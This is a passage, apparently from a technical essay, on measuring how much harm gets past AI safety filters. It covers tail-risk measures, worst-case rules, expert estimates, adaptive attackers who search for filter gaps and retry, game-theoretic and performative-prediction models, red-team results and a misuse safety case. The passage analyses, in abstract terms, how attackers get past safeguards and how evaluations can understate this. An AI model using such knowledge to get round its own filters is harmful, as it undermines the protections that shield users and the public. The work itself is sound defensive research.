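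The method assumes that losses have a known range and that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Its guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the calibration set grows. Chen, Shen and colleagues compare it with two more cautious versions whose guarantees hold for any sample size. The simpler version shifts every percentile by the same margin that Hoeffding's bound adds to an average loss. For 6,000 prompts and a 5% chance of error, the shift is 1.75 percentage points, so the calculation treats the top 1.75% of prompts as if each had the worst possible rating.

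Those prompts alone add 0.175 to the CVaR over the worst 10% on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. On a severity scale that goes up to 100,000, they would add 17,500 units, which would make the guarantee useless for filters like A and B.

### When one harm outweighs thousands

Even the mean can be almost impossible to estimate if severity is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed distributions discussed by Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, the probability of a larger loss falls roughly as a power of its size. A simple example is:

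P(severity > s) = s^(−a), for s of at least 1

The tail is heavier when a is smaller. With a = 1.1, half the harms have a severity below 1.9, but the mean is 11. The most severe millionth of harms contributes 28% of that mean. A sample of 10,000 harmful responses has a 99% chance of containing none of these, so the measured average could look stable for years and then jump when one occurs.

If a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the sample average keeps growing as more cases come in. VaR still exists, but CVaR is infinite because it averages the same extreme losses that make the mean infinite.

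Real harm has a maximum, so its true mean must be finite, but that mean can depend largely on the maximum. With a = 0.5 and a maximum severity of one million, the mean is about 2,000. Raising the maximum to eight billion raises the mean to about 179,000, although the two distributions differ only for losses above one million. It is not yet known whether harms from chatbots follow a power law, and a sample with no extreme harms can't settle the question.

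### Scoring forecasts of extreme harm

Suppose two teams forecast the harm that a filter will let through each year. A scoring function penalizes each forecast once the outcome is known, and the team with the lower average penalty wins. The contest is fair only if the correct forecast has the lowest expected penalty. According to *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), squared error meets this condition for the mean, and a weighted absolute error meets it for a percentile such as VaR. Gneiting (2009) points out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that no scoring function meets it for CVaR.

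Choosing at random between two systems with the same CVaR can produce a higher CVaR than either has alone. CVaR at 50% is the average harm in the worst half of cases. If one system always causes 4 units of harm, its CVaR is 4. If another causes 8 units in a quarter of cases and none in the rest, its worst half also averages 4. When a coin toss chooses the system for each case, one case in eight causes 8 units and half cause 4, so the worst half averages 5.

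If a forecast of 4 had the lowest expected penalty for each system alone, it would also have the lowest for the mixture, because the mixture's expected penalty is the average of the two systems' expected penalties. But the correct forecast for the mixture is 5, so no penalty rule can give the correct forecast the lowest expected penalty in all three cases.

*Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that using an unsuitable score can lead to badly mistaken conclusions. For example, squared error would rank a forecast of 182,500 for filter A's CVaR above the correct forecast of about 480,000, because squared error is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean.

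Fissler and Ziegel prove in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that a suitable score exists, under mild conditions, if each team reports VaR and CVaR together. Roughly, CVaR is the mean of the losses beyond the VaR, so once the VaR is known, CVaR can be scored as a mean.

Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no such remedy works for some other features of the tail, including the largest possible loss and the power a. When two distributions are mixed in any proportion, these features take the value of the more extreme one. No average score can reliably rank forecasts of them, and under mild conditions this remains true even if forecasters also report any fixed number of ordinary quantities, such as means and percentiles.

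Scoring the whole forecast distribution can also barely penalize large errors about extreme losses. Suppose severity never exceeds 100, and a forecaster adds a tiny chance of a heavy-tailed loss to an otherwise perfect forecast. The largest possible loss in the forecast rises from 100 to infinity, but the expected score can be arbitrarily close to the perfect forecast's if the added chance is small enough.

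Some comparisons of extreme risks are still possible despite these results. The chance that severity exceeds a fixed level, such as 100,000, is the mean of a series of zeros and ones, so the Brier score can rank forecasts of that chance. Researchers can also estimate the shape of a tail with methods that don't rely on average scores, such as extreme value theory.

The remaining problem is a lack of data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score. An evaluator would have to see no extreme responses pass filter A for about two years to reject, at the 5% level, the estimate that it passes 1.46 a year. For filter B's estimate of 0.0365 a year, they would need about 82 years.

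### Replies to the objection

One reply is that expected value can account for aversion to disaster through the severity weights. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, reconciles Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk with expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker averages how bad each outcome is to them. On this view, a developer who prefers B to A believes that an extreme harm is worse than 100,000 minor ones. Raising the weight on extreme harm breaks the tie in B's favour without any new measure.

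Weighting by severity works for a single response but not for harms that come in clusters. Suppose one service has an extreme miss every year, while another has none for nine years and then ten in a week. Expected residual risk is the same for both at any severity weight, because the expected value of a sum is the same however its parts depend on each other. A developer who considers the cluster worse has to add up the harm from all responses in a period and then apply the weight to the total.

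Another reply is that the mean may be the right measure for a regulator who oversees many systems. If 1,000 independent services use filter A, together they have about 1,460 extreme misses a year, and that number varies little. Their combined CVaR at 95% is about 190 million units, compared with 184 million for 1,000 services with filter B. For a single service, A's CVaR was almost twice B's. This reply is sound as long as the services fail independently. If they all use the same filter, a wording that gets past one copy will probably get past the others, so pooling gives much less protection.

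The lack of data on extreme harms is a largely valid objection to tail measures, but it also applies to the mean when those harms dominate it. If extreme harms were ten times rarer than the developer believed, filter A's expected harm would fall from 182,500 to 51,100 units a year, and its CVaR from about 480,000 to about 157,000. Both original estimates would have been more than three times too high. Leaving out the CVaR would not correct the error in expected harm.

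### Hard limits and stress tests

A developer can set a separate limit for the worst outcomes instead of including them in an average. In Srivastava's R-BED framework, business benefit cannot justify violating a categorical prohibition, and a developer cannot deploy a system until evidence shows that it complies.

Suppose a company allows at most a 5% chance per year of missing any extreme harm. Filter B meets this limit, with a chance of about 4%, but filter A, with a chance of 77%, does not. Filter B's result depends on a 1% miss rate and on one extreme harm every 100 days before filtering. By the rule of three, about 300 independent trials without a miss would support the miss rate, provided the test requests resemble real ones. The frequency of extreme harms has to be estimated from other evidence.

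R-BED also reports stressed loss and tail loss separately from expected loss. Stressed loss is the loss in a specified severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that several safeguards share, and doesn't require a probability for that scenario. Tail loss, such as CVaR, is reported only when there is a defensible loss distribution. Each severe or irreversible consequence in the assessment needs at least one stress scenario, even if the expected loss is low.

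A stress test would help the company decide whether it could cope if an extreme response passed the filter, for example by finding and warning the people affected. It would not distinguish filter A from filter B, because an extreme response can pass either one. Its weakness is that the result depends on which scenarios someone thinks of.

### The worst case over plausible probabilities

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes a rule for a developer who has an estimate of the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. The developer declares a tolerance ε, the share of the probability that might belong anywhere, and assumes that this share falls on the worst outcome:

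worst-case risk = (1 − ε) × expected loss + ε × largest possible loss

SAGE measures catastrophic loss on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose answering a request has an expected loss of 0.001, its largest possible loss is 1, and ε is 0.01. The worst-case risk is 0.00099 + 0.01, or about 0.011, eleven times the expected loss.

The system first rules out every action whose worst-case risk exceeds a ceiling. It then chooses among the rest by comparing drawbacks such as refusing harmless requests, invading privacy and causing delay. If every action exceeds the ceiling, it takes the one with the lowest worst-case risk. False alarms therefore don't affect whether an action is safe enough, unlike in the total from the second section, where enough of them can outweigh a disaster.

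The rule can become very strict. With ε at 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.005, the system would refuse any request whose answer could, in the worst case, cause the maximum loss, however unlikely that was. The decision would then depend mostly on ε and the judgment of the worst case, and hardly at all on the detector's estimate. Eslamimehr's experiment doesn't test this balance. It compares how ten models answered 84 test cases each, and the rule did not control any real traffic.

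*SAGE* also gives a limit on what extra filters can achieve against rare disasters. Suppose that with probability γ something goes wrong that could disable every filter at once, and that otherwise their misses are independent. Then:

P(all filters miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × product of the miss rates

If γ is 1% and two filters have miss rates of 10% and 20%, the upper limit on their joint miss rate is about 3%. Adding more filters can bring this limit close to 1% but never below it. To guarantee a joint miss rate below 1%, the developer has to make the shared failure less likely, for example by using filters with different training data and suppliers.

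### Asking experts

When there are no records of a disaster, Kaplan and Garrick recommend treating probability as a degree of belief. They define the scale with a lottery: an expert who gives a disaster a probability of 0.1% should be as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing one particular coupon from a basket of 1,000. They also suggest adding an "other" category for scenarios that nobody has thought of and giving it a probability. This makes it clear that the list of scenarios is incomplete, but someone still has to choose the probability.

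Experts could estimate the chance of a disaster with and without a safety filter. The difference between the two estimates, multiplied by the severity of the disaster, gives the expected harm that the filter prevents. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked for similar estimates of biological risk with and without safeguards.

How a developer combines experts' estimates can matter more than any single estimate. If three experts put the annual chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%, the average is 1.7%, nearly all of it from the 5% estimate. The median is 0.1%, and the geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is about 0.17%. An expected value calculated from the average would be 17 times as high as one from the median.

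Experience will rarely show which expert was right. If one expert puts the risk of a disaster at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%, the first gives ten years without a disaster a chance of about 99%, and the second about 90%. Ten such years would hardly favour either expert, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

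## Why attackers who adapt break the score

The formula for expected residual risk averages over a fixed prompt distribution, D(x). That suits users who neither know nor care how the filter behaves. An adaptive adversary learns what the filter blocks and sends something else, so the prompts depend on the filter too:

R(f) = sum over all x and y of D_f(x) × P(y | x) × s(x, y) × a_f(x, y)

The subscript f marks the terms that change with the filter f. Last month's traffic contains the prompts that people sent to last month's filter. Attackers may send different prompts to a new filter, so its score on the old traffic may not match its score in use. This change in traffic also undermines conformal guarantees, which assume exchangeable data, and can ruin a detector's calibration.

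Suppose a service receives 1,000 kinds of harmful request, each once a day. The filter stops 999 kinds and misses one, so one harmful request a day gets through and the miss rate is 0.1%. Attackers then find out which kind passes, and they all switch to it. Now 1,000 requests a day get through and the miss rate is 100%, although the filter, the model and the number of harmful requests have not changed.

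This is an extreme case, because it assumes that every kind of request serves every attacker equally well. That is plausible if the kinds are different wordings of one question, but much less so if they are different goals, since someone who wants help with fraud gains nothing from a gap in the filter's coverage of weapons. Still, if only 10% of the blocked attackers could switch, about 101 requests a day would get through, roughly 100 times the measured number.

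### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of passing the filter, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. A prompt filter with a fixed threshold gives identical prompts identical scores, so sending one prompt 1,000 times has the same 0.1% chance of success as sending it once. An attacker who instead tries each of the 1,000 kinds of request is certain to find the gap. Attackers can also learn from each refusal, which raises their chances on later attempts. A company that bans suspicious accounts reduces the number of attempts they can make.

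The rule of three, which applies when a test finds no misses, also assumes independent trials under the conditions of real use. Attackers who adapt change those conditions.

### The average, the worst case and limited effort

Two hypothetical filters show how much the choice of measure matters. The patchy filter always misses one of the 1,000 kinds of request and always stops the rest. The even filter lets through a random 1% of attempts of every kind.

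| Attacker's chance of success | Patchy filter | Even filter |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, average over all kinds | 0.1% | 1% |
| One attempt, worst kind | 100% | 1% |
| 10 attempts, gap unknown | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 attempts, gap unknown | 10% | 63% |
| 10 attempts, gap known | 100% | 9.6% |

The patchy filter is ten times better on average and 100 times worse in the worst case. Neither comparison describes an attacker who can make ten attempts but doesn't know where the gap is. That attacker does best by trying ten different kinds of request, which gets past the patchy filter 1% of the time.

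A worst-case score doesn't account for effort, so a filter with a gap that experts would need two years to find scores the same as one that a beginner can pass in a minute. But an estimate based on effort depends on what attackers know when they start. Once one person finds the patchy filter's gap and publishes it, nobody else has to search for it, whereas nothing published about the even filter would help the next attacker.

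### Attack as a game

Spam filters faced this problem long before chatbots did. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, model spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The spammer gains when an unwanted email gets through and pays a cost for each change made to disguise it. Innocent senders change nothing. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get the email past the filter, and makes them only if:

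cost of the cheapest disguise < gain from getting through

A filter can deter attackers even if they could get past it. Suppose an email's log-odds of being spam are 3 units above the filter's threshold, and each change the spammer can make to the email lowers them by 1 unit and costs 2 pence. Getting the email past the filter then costs 6 pence, which is worthwhile for a spammer who earns 10 pence from a delivered email but not for one who earns 4 pence. If a better filter puts the same email 6 units above the threshold, getting it through costs 12 pence and both spammers give up.

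Disguising an attack can also make it less useful to the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues point out that spammers won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product. Someone who disguises a question to a chatbot may likewise get an answer too vague to use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) centers its model on the trade-off an attacker faces when adapting to a classifier.

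A later version, Dritsoula (2017), stresses that the attacker's aim need not be the exact opposite of the defender's. A fraudster who makes £100 from a scam may cost the victim £5,000, but will give up if getting past the filter takes more than £100 worth of time. Assuming that attackers will spend any amount of time or money to cause harm would overstate the risk from this fraudster.

In principle, a developer could look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one always exists in a simple version of the game, where each change to a message is either impossible for the spammer or reduces the spammer's payoff by a fixed amount. Finding it requires knowing the exact probability of every message, and in the general game the best known methods take time that grows triply exponentially with the number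 of features.

The paper therefore studies one move by each side. The spammer responds as well as possible to an ordinary filter, and the developer then builds the best filter against that response. The paper reports that this filter can greatly outperform an ordinary one at detecting spam. The calculation assumes that each side knows the other's costs, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely in practice.

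### Retraining on the last attack

Developers usually respond to new attacks by retraining the filter on them. Whether repeated retraining ever leads to a stable filter is a question in performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a model's performative risk as its average loss on the data that result from using that model. R(f) above is a performative risk. The paper defines decoupled risk as the loss of one model on data that result from using another. A developer who scores a new filter on old traffic is measuring decoupled risk.

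They then ask when repeated retraining leads to a stable model, one that further retraining would leave unchanged. They prove that it does if the loss function is well behaved (smooth and strongly convex) and the data respond gently enough to changes in the model:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

Here θ and θ′ are two settings of the model, and ε must be small. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

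Attackers looking for gaps can change their behavior sharply in response to a new filter. Suppose they make 100 attempts a day and can choose between two kinds of request, and the developer can't block both without too many false alarms. While attackers use the first kind, the developer trains the filter to block it, and the new filter stops every attack in last week's data. The attackers then switch to the second kind, and all 100 attempts get through. When the developer retrains the filter to block the second kind, the attackers switch back to the first, and the cycle repeats. Each new filter has a decoupled risk of zero and the highest possible performative risk.

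A filter that blocked each kind of attack at random half the time would let through 50 attacks a day, whichever kind the attackers chose. Dritsoula notes that most security games in earlier work have an equilibrium in which the players choose at random, which gives defenders a reason to do the same. Randomness offers less protection against attackers who keep trying, though. An attacker who can try twice would get past this filter 75% of the time.

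*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that retraining reaches stability, whether the data respond gently or not, if the algorithm has sublinear regret. That is, its average loss per round ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. But a stable filter can still be unsafe. The random filter is stable if attackers split evenly between the two kinds of request, and half of the attacks still get through.

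*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that adversarial attacks can count as a form of performative prediction. The idea of a gradual response fits the paper's example, drivers who all follow the same route advice and cause a traffic jam, better than it fits a few attackers. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly people respond, while models like that of Dalvi and colleagues start from what people want. For safety filters, the attackers' aims and budgets seem the better starting point.

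### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. Methods that the US Department of Homeland Security used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure relied on this formula:

risk = P(attack) × P(success given an attack) × consequence

The formula "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" has the same structure as the base rate times the miss rate times the average severity. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objects that the formula ignores correlations between the factors, and that guessing probabilities for intelligent opponents' actions can produce mistaken estimates. He recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

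In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended the formula as a useful first indicator. They argued that the probability of an attack, like that of an earthquake, depends on current knowledge. Brown and Cox (2011) responded with examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and a terrorist learns the ranking. The terrorist rules out the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may not work. The terrorist therefore carries out the third, which makes the experts' ranking wrong.

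Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from B to 100,000, or the deaths from either attack to 200,000. An attacker who knows only the two probabilities will choose B, but one who can find out beforehand that B would fail will choose A.

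| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths, defending B | Expected deaths, defending both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox calculate the middle row, where defending B saves 540,000 lives and defending both saves 576,000. The other rows follow from their assumptions. They recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out make the choice with the lowest expected loss in the worst plausible case. Here, that means defending both.

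They also argue that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both options, because an attacker who learns that both would fail won't attack. But by their own numbers, this research raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack that still happens succeeds.

Records of past attacks can be just as misleading. In an invented record from the same paper, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11%, which makes A look like the greater weakness. But B worked better for both elite attackers (91% versus 50%) and ordinary ones (10% versus 5%). B's overall success rate was low because nearly everyone who tried it was an ordinary attacker. Strengthening the defences against A could push elite attackers towards B and lead to more successful attacks. A filter's miss rates for different kinds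 of request can mislead in the same way if skilled attackers prefer some kinds to others.

Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is right, but their examples don't show how often the formula fails in practice or how a defender would find out what attackers can learn.

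Other researchers tried to model attackers' choices while still using probabilities. Gregory Parnell warned in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* that treating opponents' decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several methods to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that modelling the attacker's decision helps break the complex task of judging how attackers will respond to a defence into simpler judgments. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, explore another framework for intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes. For a safety filter, these approaches would replace a fixed base rate with estimates of how many attackers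 there are, what they want and how hard they will try.

### How developers test filters against people

Many of the tests in earlier sections, including those of ProbGuard, used fixed collections of prompts. Developers measure adaptation with a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards and can change their approach as they learn.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic tested its filters this way over thousands of hours of red teaming. The company trained the filters on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about harmful and permissible content. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples. A separate prompt filter can also catch attempts to get around the answer filter.

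Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the successor system. No attack led it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. At its refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million exchanges a day would refuse 500 of them. The system used one-fortieth as much computation as a simpler design that also read prompts and answers together.

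These results give both the effort and the price, which a miss rate alone does not, but they are still consistent with a lot of risk. If successes came at a constant rate per hour, seeing none in 1,700 hours would put the upper limit on that rate at about one every 570 hours, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 people who each spent an hour trying would find about 18 successful attacks. The true number could be much lower, since most members of the public are less skilled than a red team. However, this test counts an attack as a success only if it works on all eight questions, and someone with one harmful goal may need only one answer.

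The UK AI Security Institute has published a five-step process for evaluating safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which has several authors from the institute, applies the whole process to an imaginary company. The developer states which people and harms the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, uses two steps to evaluate them before and after release, and combines the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

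### From attackers' effort to remaining risk

The example's main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't raise the expected amount of large-scale harm by more than a set threshold, T. The claim covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause such harm.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests representing the steps an attacker would need help with. Red-team testers then try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer) and plots the number of requests each tester gets fulfilled against the time spent.

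The developer would ban real users who kept making suspicious requests, but banning testers would interrupt the experiment. Instead, the developer lets testers continue and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team estimates the right penalty by testing how hard it is to return after a ban.

The next step turns time into risk. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time:

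annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average is over how long people persist. The developer calculates this risk for the protected assistant and for a world without the assistant, and the difference between them is the uplift. (The published equation for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

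The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If an attacker needs 50 days with the unprotected assistant to reach a 1% chance of success, and the safeguards add 50 days, the attacker needs 100 days to reach the same chance with the protected assistant. The table uses invented figures and assumes ten attempts a year, damage of 1,000 units per success, and safeguards that double the time needed.

| Days before giving up | Share of novices | Success, no assistant | Success, unprotected | Success, protected |
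|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 200 | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Annual harm | | 40 units | 310 units | 90 units |

The unprotected assistant adds 270 units of harm a year and the protected one adds 50. With a threshold of 100 units, the company could release only the protected version.

Testing continues after release because the public may find weaknesses that the red team missed. The developer pays for reports of new weaknesses and keeps updating the estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

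Clymer and colleagues check that deadline with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices still need time to do the work. One month would therefore be soon enough, given the values they chose.

### Weak points in the safety case

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. If publicity about the assistant raised attempts from 10 to 20 in the example, annual harm with the protected assistant would rise from 90 to 180 units. Annual harm without the assistant would stay at 40 units, so the uplift would rise from 50 to 140, above the threshold of 100.

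Srivastava's formula for misuse in R-BED makes this dependence explicit:

expected misuse loss = P(attempt) × P(success given the attempt and the controls) × average severity of a success

Srivastava warns that the probability of an attempt changes with the system and its controls, so an estimate holds only for the level of effort and the version tested. A company that doubles its number of users or updates its model should check last year's estimate before reusing it.

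The safety case also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The calculation keeps the damage per success constant, so it would leave out any added harm if the assistant made successful attacks more destructive. To include that harm, the developer would need a higher damage figure for attacks that the assistant had helped plan.

Novices in the model make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real users would probably concentrate on the requests that help most. Taken literally, the assumption can also make strong safeguards look better than they are. If the safeguards quadrupled the time needed in the example, someone who persisted for 200 days would have a 1% chance of success, compared with 2% for someone who never used the assistant. People can always stop using it, so their estimated chance should not fall below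 2%.

Attempts are not independent either, although the model assumes they are. An expert who publishes an easy way past the safeguards removes the delay for every novice at once. The simulation covers such a collapse, but assumes that it doesn't attract more attempts. The simulation also works only for harms that take a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues say that a one-month deadline is too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave that problem open.

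They describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that choosing a cautious value for every parameter could produce false warnings and burden companies needlessly. Still, the calculation has an advantage over a miss rate, because an outsider who thinks 20 attempts a year more likely than 10 can change that number and check whether the conclusion still holds.

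### Separate scores for ordinary users and attackers

A developer can avoid mixing the two groups by publishing a split score. For ordinary users, including those who ask for something harmful but don't adapt to the filter, it gives the expected residual risk from sampled traffic. For attackers, it gives an estimate at several levels of effort:

attackers' harm per day = attackers per day × P(success with that effort) × severity

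The estimate for attackers should come with the filter's version, the date, the testers' skills and what they knew at the start. Both parts should come with the false-alarm rate, since a developer can lower either one by blocking more harmless requests.

In the following example, the patchy and even filters each receive 1,000 harmful requests a day from ordinary users, spread evenly over the 1,000 kinds, and each of these requests that a filter misses causes 1 unit of harm. Each filter also faces ten attackers a day, and each attacker who succeeds causes 1,000 units.

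| Harm per day | Patchy filter | Even filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1 | 10 |
| Attackers, 10 attempts each | 100 | 956 |
| Attackers, 100 attempts each | 1,000 | 6,340 |
| Attackers who know the gap | 10,000 | no change |

A score for ordinary users alone would leave out almost all the harm that gets past either filter. The scores for ordinary users and attackers can be added, because expected values add, but the total is then uncertain because it depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try. It is safer to publish the two scores separately and let readers supply their own estimates of the number of attackers and their effort.

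The split also helps the developer choose between the filters. Suppose account bans limit each attacker to ten attempts. The patchy filter then leaves 101 units of harm a day while its gap is secret and 10,001 once it is public. The even filter always leaves 966 units a day. The patchy filter is better if its gap is public for less than about 9% of the time, or 32 days a year. If each attacker can make 100 attempts, that threshold rises to about 217 days. The developer therefore needs to know how quickly the company can find and close a published gap, which no test on a fixed set of prompts can measure.
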